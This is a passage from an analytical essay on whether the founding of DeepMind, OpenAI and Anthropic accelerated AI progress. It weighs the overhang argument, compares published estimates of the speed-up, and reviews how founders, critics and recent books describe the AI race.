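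A founder's effect could also be real but too small to detect. A model a year ahead of the trend would use four times the expected compute if compute doubles every six months, or 2.3 times if it doubles every ten months. Models from the same year differed in compute by a factor of 10 to 100, so even a speed-up of a whole year could easily go unnoticed.

In 2024, Epoch AI found that compute for the leading models had grown by four to five times a year since 2010, with no obvious change in the rate when DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic started. These figures can't separate the founders' effect from the other causes of growth, because no one can observe how compute would have grown without them. The steady rate could reasonably be cited as evidence that founders matter little, but most of the growth came from larger budgets rather than cheaper chips, and the founders helped to raise those budgets.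 Without them, growth might have slowed.

### The overhang argument

Some of OpenAI's defenders accept that it brought AI forward but argue that this made later progress slower and safer. They say it reduced overhang, the unused resources that build up while nobody scales up AI.

A simple example shows how it works. Suppose a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years, $1 million buys one unit in year 0, and nobody can ever spend more than $1 billion on one model. In one history, labs increase their spending tenfold every two years until they reach the limit. In the other, they spend $1 million until year 6, when somebody realises what larger models can do and raises spending to the limit by year 8. (All these figures are invented.)

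| Year | Spending, early scaling | Compute, early scaling | Spending, late scaling | Compute, late scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | 1 | $1 million | 1 |
| 2 | $10 million | 20 | $1 million | 2 |
| 4 | $100 million | 400 | $1 million | 4 |
| 6 | $1 billion | 8,000 | $1 million | 8 |
| 8 | $1 billion | 16,000 | $1 billion | 16,000 |

Both histories end in the same place. Suppose AI becomes dangerous somewhere between 100 and 10,000 units. With early scaling, the world enters that range about three and a half years sooner but takes about three and a half years to get through it, compared with little more than one year with late scaling. If people learn most about safety while working with nearly dangerous systems, early scaling could be better.

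In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano considered AI agents built from language models, which were attracting much less investment than the models themselves. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He considered anything from zero to 0.9 days reasonable. He also guessed that a day of safety research is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful. On those figures, the half day gained later would make up for the day lost now. He thought the value of time for making policy grew even faster, which would make the speedup a net benefit.

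He applied the same reasoning, less confidently, to chips. If labs bought every available GPU in 2023, they could train larger models the next year. To scale up further, they would have to wait for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, to produce more, and then for someone to build new factories. He thought the world would have been safer if people had somehow trained GPT-4 for $250 million in 2012, using more but less powerful computers, because further scaling would then have been very hard.

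In "Planning for AGI and beyond" (February 2023), Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it would be safest for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly. He added that an early start made slow improvement more likely because there would be less spare compute. The chip factories he later tried to fund, partly with money from the United Arab Emirates, would have increased spare compute.

His plan conflicts with Christiano's version too. Christiano noted that speeding everything up by one day must bring AGI forward by exactly one day, so if speeding up some kinds of progress by a day brings AGI forward by less than a day, speeding up others must bring it forward by more. He put improvements in the number and quality of chips well inside the second group, so by his reasoning, speeding up chip production by a day brings AGI forward by more than a day.

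The most serious objection is that investment expands the supply of hardware. The example assumed that nobody could spend more than $1 billion. Suppose early success persuades investors to put $10 billion into one model by year 8. The early scalers would then have 160,000 units, ten times as many as the late ones, and nobody would get any time back. Something like this seems to have happened. *What just happened?* cites figures showing that AI investment accounted for 39% of America's real economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now spend more on buildings and equipment than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas.

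Ngo's other objection is that AI may speed up its own research. The argument about overhang depends on something slow, such as building chip factories, to limit progress once the easy gains are gone. If AI systems can find much better methods using existing chips, factory construction no longer limits progress. Ngo doesn't expect this to happen, but he says many AI safety researchers, including Christiano, now take the possibility seriously. Anyone who does can't also rely on scarce hardware to slow later progress enough to make up for the time lost to early scaling.

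Christiano had become less sure of the defence by 2022. He wrote that the overhang effect seemed real in hindsight, and probably outweighed the direct safety research that people would have done with more time five years earlier. But slower progress would have given the small community of safety researchers more time to grow, and he thought the loss of that growth was larger. He suspected that people at OpenAI had believed the argument partly because it suited them.

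### The estimates

In that 2022 comment, Christiano, who had left OpenAI at the start of 2021, also wrote that OpenAI had had a meaningful effect on how soon powerful AI would arrive and hadn't taken this harm seriously enough. But he thought LessWrong's users significantly overestimated the harm so far, and he suspected that speeding up AI wasn't OpenAI's most important effect. He called the earlier situation, in which supposedly only DeepMind was working on AGI, "relatively flimsy", so he didn't think OpenAI had destroyed much by ending it.

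He gave no figure for the speed-up, but he guessed that bringing AI forward by a year would reduce humanity's chance of survival by less than 1%. This helps explain why he saw the speed-up as a real downside but not a decisive one. He wrote this before ChatGPT came out, and in the same comment he argued that an OpenAI focused on the long-term future should no longer release improved systems, so his fairly mild view of its past is not a defence of what it did next.

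Other people have offered numbers:

| Who | What they imagine removing | Estimated speed-up | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | His own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 | A few days, to powerful AI | A guess that he raised the pace by a few tenths of a percent |
| Christiano, 2023 | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks, to AGI | A rise of 2% to 5% in AI investment |
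| Habryka, 2023 | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks, to AGI | The same rise, but with money that does more to advance AGI |
| A critic of Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic | 3 to 5 months, to AGI | A belief that Anthropic made OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier |
| Cottier, 2022 | OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws | 6 months, to the next similar discovery or model | Interviews, trends in compute and judgment |
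| Ellen, 2025 | OpenAI | At least a few years, to a product like ChatGPT | A belief that no other company was ready to train on so much text |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. Ellen estimated when somebody would have sold a good chatbot, while Christiano estimated when AGI will arrive. A product could come three years early without changing the date of AGI much, if researchers would have kept improving the underlying models in the meantime.

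The two men also imagined removing different things. Christiano thought people were bound to notice how good language models had become, probably when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. But GPT-4 was also OpenAI's model, so his estimate of one to four weeks covers the effect of a single release, with OpenAI still in existence. It doesn't measure how much later AGI would come if nobody had founded OpenAI.

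In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano and Habryka explained enough of their reasoning for readers to check it. Christiano thought that raising investment by 2% to 5% might bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Habryka thought each dollar that ChatGPT attracted did three to five times as much to advance AGI as an average dollar of AI investment, because much of the average dollar is spent on applications. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka raised this to 8 to 16 weeks by allowing for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race far worse. That chance accounts for much of his estimate and is the hardest part to check.

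The estimate for Anthropic comes from a critic's exchange with Holden Karnofsky in mid-2023. The critic argued that OpenAI could have relaxed after ChatGPT if Anthropic hadn't been close behind. The Atlantic reported that year that OpenAI had hurried ChatGPT out after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, which gives some support to the claim about timing. But Karnofsky objected that it was "a big leap" from releasing a product some months early to reaching transformative AI that many months early. He thought the leading labs already had enough money to work at nearly full speed between ChatGPT and GPT-4, so an earlier launch didn't change their research much.

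PaLM and the chatbots from Meta and Character.AI count against Ellen's estimate of "at least a few years". Ellen notes that Google had avoided training on copyrighted text. But if Google's leaders had waited until 2025 or later, the engineers who left would have had years to embarrass them with rival products. A delay of one or two years fits the evidence better.

Adding the rows together would be a mistake. Christiano complained that the influence people credit to ChatGPT, GPT-3, Microsoft's investment, Google's decisions and good GPUs adds up to far more than all the progress there has been. A commenter replied that this can happen without anybody making an error. If two people start a company that neither would have started alone, each is responsible for the whole company, so their contributions add up to two companies. The same may be true of OpenAI's researchers and Microsoft's money.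 If GPT-3 needed both, removing either would have delayed it as much as removing both.

### What a year is worth now

A speed-up of a few weeks sounds trivial, but AI now changes a great deal in a few weeks. METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, it reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. There are three and a third such periods in a year, and 2 to the power of 3.33 is about 10. So a field that is a year ahead has models that can do tasks ten times as long:

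| Time gained | Increase in the length of task |
|---|---|
| 1 week | About 5% |
| 4 weeks | About 20% |
| 16 weeks | About twofold |
| 6 months | About threefold |
| 1 year | About tenfold |

The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. At the current pace, models a year behind them would manage less than three hours. Progress used to be slower. METR's earlier estimate, for 2019 to early 2025, was a doubling about every seven months, or a little over threefold growth per year.

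If OpenAI brought GPT-3 forward by a year in 2020, it would have made today's models ten times better only if AI were still a year ahead in 2026 of where it would otherwise have been.

### Do early gains last?

In his exchange with Karnofsky, the critic of Anthropic argued that releasing a product early brings transformative AI forward by at least the same amount of time. He said the gain should grow, because an early product attracts money and talent sooner and better AI helps to build the next AI. Karnofsky replied that all of this would have happened before transformative AI anyway. If each step happens three months earlier, transformative AI also arrives three months earlier, and he saw no reason for it to arrive six months earlier.

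Karnofsky is right about this, even if AI speeds up its own research. Suppose the pace of progress depends only on how good AI already is. A world that reaches GPT-3 a year early will then go through the same stages as the other world, always a year ahead. As progress accelerates, the gap in capability between the two worlds grows, but the lead remains one year. The lead can grow only if the early release changes the pace itself, for example by bringing in competitors and investors who would otherwise never have entered.

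A gain in time can also shrink, because AI depends on some things that an early advance doesn't speed up. Training GPT-3 a year sooner doesn't bring general improvements in chips a year sooner, and students still take about five years to finish a doctorate. If AI has to wait for better chips or new researchers, the world that is ahead slows down and the other catches up.

*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines a history in which the gain disappears almost completely. Without DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Chinese companies quietly use modest language models for office work, and most people first hear of such models in 2025. When the companies finally notice that scaling works, they have much better chips, so they can build a model the size of GPT-4 for a few million dollars instead of more than $100 million. By about 2027, having done hardly any safety research,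 they have mostly caught up with the progress that *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast from 2025, predicted for the real world.

The essay admits that none of this is evidence. The story's fast ending also depends on the Dutch company ASML conveniently licensing its machines for making the most advanced chips to several other firms during the pandemic, for reasons unrelated to AI. Without that, years of low demand for AI chips would have left the world with fewer factories to make them, and the late starters would have needed longer to catch up. The essay is still a useful warning against assuming that a three-year delay to GPT-3 would have delayed AGI by three years.

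How much of OpenAI's early lead has survived therefore depends on what has limited AI progress since 2020. If the main limit was the pace of hardware progress, a year gained early on may amount to only a few months now. If it was investors' willingness to pay, the year may have survived intact or even grown, because success with one model persuaded them to pay for the next. The spending since 2023 suggests that investors were the main limit. If AI does more and more of the research itself, schedules such as the length of a doctorate will matter less, so a month a lab gains in 2026 is more likely to last until AGI than a month OpenAI gained in 2018.

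## How founders, critics and historians tell the story

Much of the evidence behind these estimates comes from people who worked at the labs and from journalists who interviewed them. They mostly agree about what happened and when, but disagree about which event started the race, and so about who is to blame for it.

### The founders' own accounts

Musk has come closest to admitting that he sped up AI. In July 2026 he told The Economist that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and that Anthropic had then split off from OpenAI and taken the lead. He said these actions had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention" (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026).

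Musk added that "all roads lead to acceleration", so he could either be sad about it or "join the club". He also thought people probably shouldn't press a button to stop AI if one existed, because AI's most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. He admits he sped AI up, but he no longer seems sure that this was bad. His decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests", according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, since his companies are developing AI models and humanoid robots.

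In 2023 Musk regretted losing OpenAI. He told Fox News that he had taken his "eye off the ball" and that OpenAI had become closed and profit-seeking (Jackson, *Elon Musk says he 'kind of took my eye off the ball'*). He also called himself a "huge idiot" for letting go of it (Berger, *Elon Musk has regrets about ChatGPT*, 2023). Neither complaint implies that founding OpenAI was a mistake. By July 2026 he had lost his lawsuit, and the two companies he described as speeding AI up were both his competitors. He may not have wanted Google to go faster, but his emails show that he wanted OpenAI to hurry, so his claim about his intentions is only half right.

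On 3 February 2023, Altman posted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". His reasons, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), were that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when few people took AGI seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

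OpenAI's creation horrified Yudkowsky. In a podcast interview, he recalled crying alone and thinking, "Oh, so this is what humanity will elect to do." *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), which quotes both men, suggests that Altman may have been trolling him.

Even if he was, his reasons deserve checking. Yudkowsky did help DeepMind get funded, although Hassabis would probably have reached Thiel without him before long. Altman should know why he started OpenAI, but the reason he gave Musk when he proposed it in 2015 was Google. Yudkowsky's warnings plausibly drew people into the field, because a reader could believe him that AGI was possible and ignore him about the danger. The claim that he did "more than anyone else" is much harder to defend, because he didn't build the models or raise the billions. He comes first only if he gets credit for everything done by the people he influenced,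 including Altman.

Altman has occasionally worried about his own part. In 2023 he said he lost the most sleep over the hypothetical idea that OpenAI had already done something really bad by launching ChatGPT. His private reasoning before the launch was more competitive. In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, he argued that releasing a model would help "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it harder for new efforts to get funded. The email came out in the trial, and the programmer Simon Willison later quoted it on his blog. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the email, but rivals instead hurried out chatbots of their own, and investors put far more money into generative AI. If the email reflects his real thinking, Altman helped to speed up the field while trying to keep others out of it.

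Hassabis readily takes credit for the early years. In the June 2026 talk published by McDowell, he said the broad arcs of his 2010 plan had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps", and that AlphaGo may have been the start of the modern AI era. In April he told a London audience that he had expected DeepMind to have the field to itself for four or five years. He said it was now "only one actor", alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese labs, as Ahmed reported in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (2026). He treats the race as something that happened to DeepMind, but if AlphaGo did start the modern era, it also showed competitors what they lacked.

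Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2023 that Anthropic hadn't caused the big acceleration of the previous winter, and that he thought Google's reaction mattered far more than anything else. This is a fair defence of Anthropic, which had held back Claude's release, but it leaves out his earlier work at OpenAI. Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that Amodei's racing on OpenAI's behalf helped create the problem he now says he is solving at Anthropic, and calls this a notable blind spot. Hassabis and Amodei, neither of whom released ChatGPT, both put the emphasis on it.

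### Four books

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) presents OpenAI as the main cause of the race. She attributes AI's path to "thousands of subjective choices" by the people with the power to be in the room, according to C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*. Science News' review of the book, *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?*, also describes OpenAI's rise as largely setting the pace of the race. Hao conducted more than 300 interviews with around 260 people and obtained a large collection of correspondence and documents.

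After her first profile of OpenAI, the company refused to speak to her for three years, and it later withdrew an invitation to interview employees at its headquarters, according to The Nation (2025). She therefore had to rely more on people willing to talk without the company's approval, who may be more critical than those who stayed silent. Ngo thinks she often tries to "score points" against the tech industry. But she interviewed Amodei in 2019, before anyone knew how OpenAI would turn out. Such an interview is better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed at the time than most of what they have said since.

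Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, had more cooperation for *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman that draws on more than 250 interviews, including some with him. Altman posted that OpenAI had taken part in only two books, hers and one by Ashlee Vance. The book centers on Altman's ambition and his talent for raising money. It also describes a dinner in November 2023 at which Thiel, one of OpenAI's first backers, warned Altman that Yudkowsky had won half of OpenAI's staff over to his views. Nine months earlier, Altman had credited Yudkowsky with helping to start the company.

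Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is the most sympathetic to its subject. Mallaby spent more than 30 hours with Hassabis and spoke to 100 people around him. When someone at the London event asked whether the world could trust Hassabis, who was on stage with him, Mallaby said he was "very confident" that Hassabis's values were good, according to Ahmed. *The Infinity Man*, a commentary on the book, notes that most of the interviews seem to take place in a cosy North London pub, and argues that the setting is meant to contrast Hassabis with Musk and Altman.

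Mallaby does include criticism. He told Axios that people call Hassabis "messianic" and say that his wish to win distorts DeepMind's mission. In a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, where he is a senior fellow, Mallaby compares Hassabis to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who created the atom bomb but couldn't control its use. He suggests that all great scientists may share this fate. The comparison is a little too kind, because Hassabis lost control of DeepMind partly by selling it to Google.

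Mallaby offers at least three starting points for the race. Only one can have started it, though each could have made it faster. In his account, OpenAI's founding in 2015 was the Fall, the scaling up of GPT-2 was "the starting gun", and after ChatGPT "the incentives for gradualism crumbled".

Paul Christiano denies that he supported scaling up GPT-2. A document from 2019 would be stronger evidence than either man's account.

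The *Book review* that describes the book's "Out of Eden" chapter also disputes the view that a race was inevitable. The reviewer thinks Mallaby leans towards this view, partly because competition with China made it nearly impossible to stop competition within America. The reviewer replies that countries more hostile to each other have signed treaties on nuclear weapons, and that much of Mallaby's own evidence points to Altman and Musk starting a race for reasons unrelated to China. The reviewer also couldn't tell whether the sentence about China gave Mallaby's opinion or Hassabis's, a common problem with biographies whose subjects cooperate.

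The book also contains a detail that counts against inevitability. According to the review, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its own chatbot. If so, a mistake helped set the launch date. But other companies were already offering chatbots to the public, so the rumour is a better explanation for the timing of the launch than for the boom that followed.

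*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is more an argument about the future than a history. They contend that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods will kill everyone, and they want governments to stop anyone from building it. On this view the founders' characters hardly matter, because a careful company and a reckless one would produce the same result. Any past speed-up matters mainly because it leaves less time to organise a ban.

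Their own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is also part of the history they criticise, and not only because of Yudkowsky's introductions. As Ngo understands it, the institute once justified trying to build AGI itself by arguing that nobody could align the kind of AI that others were likely to build. It didn't succeed, so the attempt is little evidence about the speed-up, but it does show that the labs' founders weren't the only people to conclude that they should build AGI because they feared it.

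### Did the movement that warned about AI create the labs?

In a 2026 exchange on LessWrong, one participant made a more serious version of Altman's remark about Yudkowsky, directed at everybody who tried to organise people around the danger of AI. The participant argued that, loosely speaking, the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic resulted from "capacity-building", meaning efforts to recruit, train and fund people to work on catastrophic risks. If the three labs count as results of capacity-building, the participant wrote, it has probably done far more harm than good so far.

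Oliver Habryka replied that anyone who counts the costs that broadly must count the benefits as broadly. The movement had a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and it was one of the few places people could turn to for ideas about what to do. He thought this might outweigh the harm from speeding AI up, though he also found it quite plausible that the net effect was negative. Another participant agreed with his reasoning. They doubted that a world with slower AI progress would have used the extra time well, and thought that without the movement people might have faced the same dangers "more blindly".

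Habryka is right that the same rule should apply to both sides, but the rule doesn't settle the answer. In an invented example, the movement brings AGI forward from year 31 to year 30, and serious safety research from year 15 to year 10. That leaves 20 years for safety research before AGI instead of 16. But if the research would have begun only six months later without the movement, the movement leaves 20 years instead of 20 and a half. So the answer depends on how soon others would have given similar warnings, as well as how soon others would have founded similar labs.

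The movement's defenders therefore can't excuse the labs by saying that somebody else would have built them, then take full credit for the safety research without asking whether somebody else would have done that too. A commenter on *What just happened?* called a similar move "a kind of accounting fraud", in which people count the good effects of their actions as making a difference but not the bad ones. Critics who blame the movement for everything that followed from the labs should also credit it with whatever good the labs have done.

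The charge also depends on who belonged to the movement. Shane Legg clearly did, since he had posted on LessWrong and given talks about the dangers of AGI before he co-founded DeepMind. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd", the circle around Yudkowsky's conference, though he shared its belief that a single project offered the best chance of safe AI. Musk and Altman took the danger seriously but had their own companies and ambitions, and nobody had recruited or trained them. The charge fits Anthropic best, because several founders and early investors had close ties to effective altruism. But Anthropic was the last of the three companies to be founded, when other investors were becoming interested.

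Habryka expected some capacity-building to be extremely good and some to be extremely bad. His rough test was whether it sends people to places where they have an incentive to build more powerful AI or gain power for themselves, or to places where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. An introduction to a DeepMind investor fails that test, while a public argument about the risks mostly passes. The other participant thought the harm would be much smaller in future anyway, because so many people with no interest in catastrophic risk were now working on AI and investing in it.

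### Is the race a story that suits the companies?

Other critics reject the terms both sides use to discuss the race. Hao argues that OpenAI's reasoning worked only if AGI was inevitable, even though nobody could say what AGI was. Once people accepted that it was coming, the company could justify almost any new model as preparation for it. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further, treating "AI" largely as a marketing term and the people who fear it as another source of hype. In their view, a company benefits when critics say its product might end the world, because that makes the product sound powerful.

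In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to the "TESCREAL bundle", their name for a group of linked ideologies that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. They want developers to build systems with limited, well-defined purposes, which engineers can test properly. Their politics are very different from Altman's, but they agree with him that the people who worry about AGI helped create the effort to build it.

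These critics are right that talk of a race can be useful to a company, since it can help raise money and gives politicians a reason not to regulate. The *Book review* similarly suggests that people cite China as "a rationalization" for competing for less noble reasons. But talk of a race can be useful to companies and still be true. Musk described his fear of DeepMind, and Kevin Scott his fear of Google, in private emails that were not written to impress customers. The claim that AI's power is mostly hype has also become less plausible, since the best models can now do software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day.

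Hao's point about inevitability still holds despite this objection, because it doesn't depend on AI being weak. If every company believes that AGI is coming regardless of what it does, each has less reason to hold back, and by acting on that belief they help bring AGI about.

### Problems with the evidence

Nearly everyone with inside knowledge of these decisions has something to gain from how they describe them. When Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, defended Altman's safety record in November 2023, he began by disclosing that he stood to profit from working there. In 2019 he had strongly opposed any future commercialisation of AI. He may have changed his mind because of what he learned in those four years or because of his job, and even he might not be able to tell which.

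The documents have a different bias. OpenAI's history is unusually well documented because its founders fell out and went to court, where lawyers on each side chose the messages that helped them. Historians have no comparable collection from inside DeepMind or Anthropic. OpenAI may look more calculating than the other labs partly because more of its private messages are public. Altman's 2022 email about making it harder for new efforts to get funded looks bad, for example, but nobody knows how often the leaders of other labs wrote similar things.

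Memory is also unreliable, especially about doubts. While writing *What just happened?*, Ngo reread an old LessWrong post that discussed criticism of AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he was afraid that the AI safety community would alienate OpenAI, and he was horrified to see how deferential he had been. LessWrong had recorded his vote, but most people who supported OpenAI in 2019 left no such record and could now wrongly remember having been sceptical.

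Restraint is even harder to document. A researcher at the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague wrote that in early 2023 his group discussed how to give language models somewhere to write down their thoughts and how to make them better agents. The group didn't publish these ideas because it thought they would mainly advance capabilities. It got "~zero credit" for this and then had trouble retaining people and raising money.

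But anyone can claim to have had a good idea and kept quiet. One commenter suggested publishing a coded fingerprint of each idea, so that its author could later prove when they had it. Another replied that showing the idea was any good might take so much writing and experimenting that nobody would bother. Sam Marks of Anthropic pointed out that the effects of doing something are easier to see than the effects of not doing it, which biases people's judgments of past work in favour of action. The same bias makes any history of AI focus mostly on people who built things, and probably understate how much others slowed progress by declining to.

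Writers also like to explain large events through a few memorable people. A reader of the *Book review*, for example, concluded that a drunken argument between Musk and Larry Page had put humanity in much more danger. Even without the argument, Altman would have had his idea for a lab, though he might have needed another famous donor.
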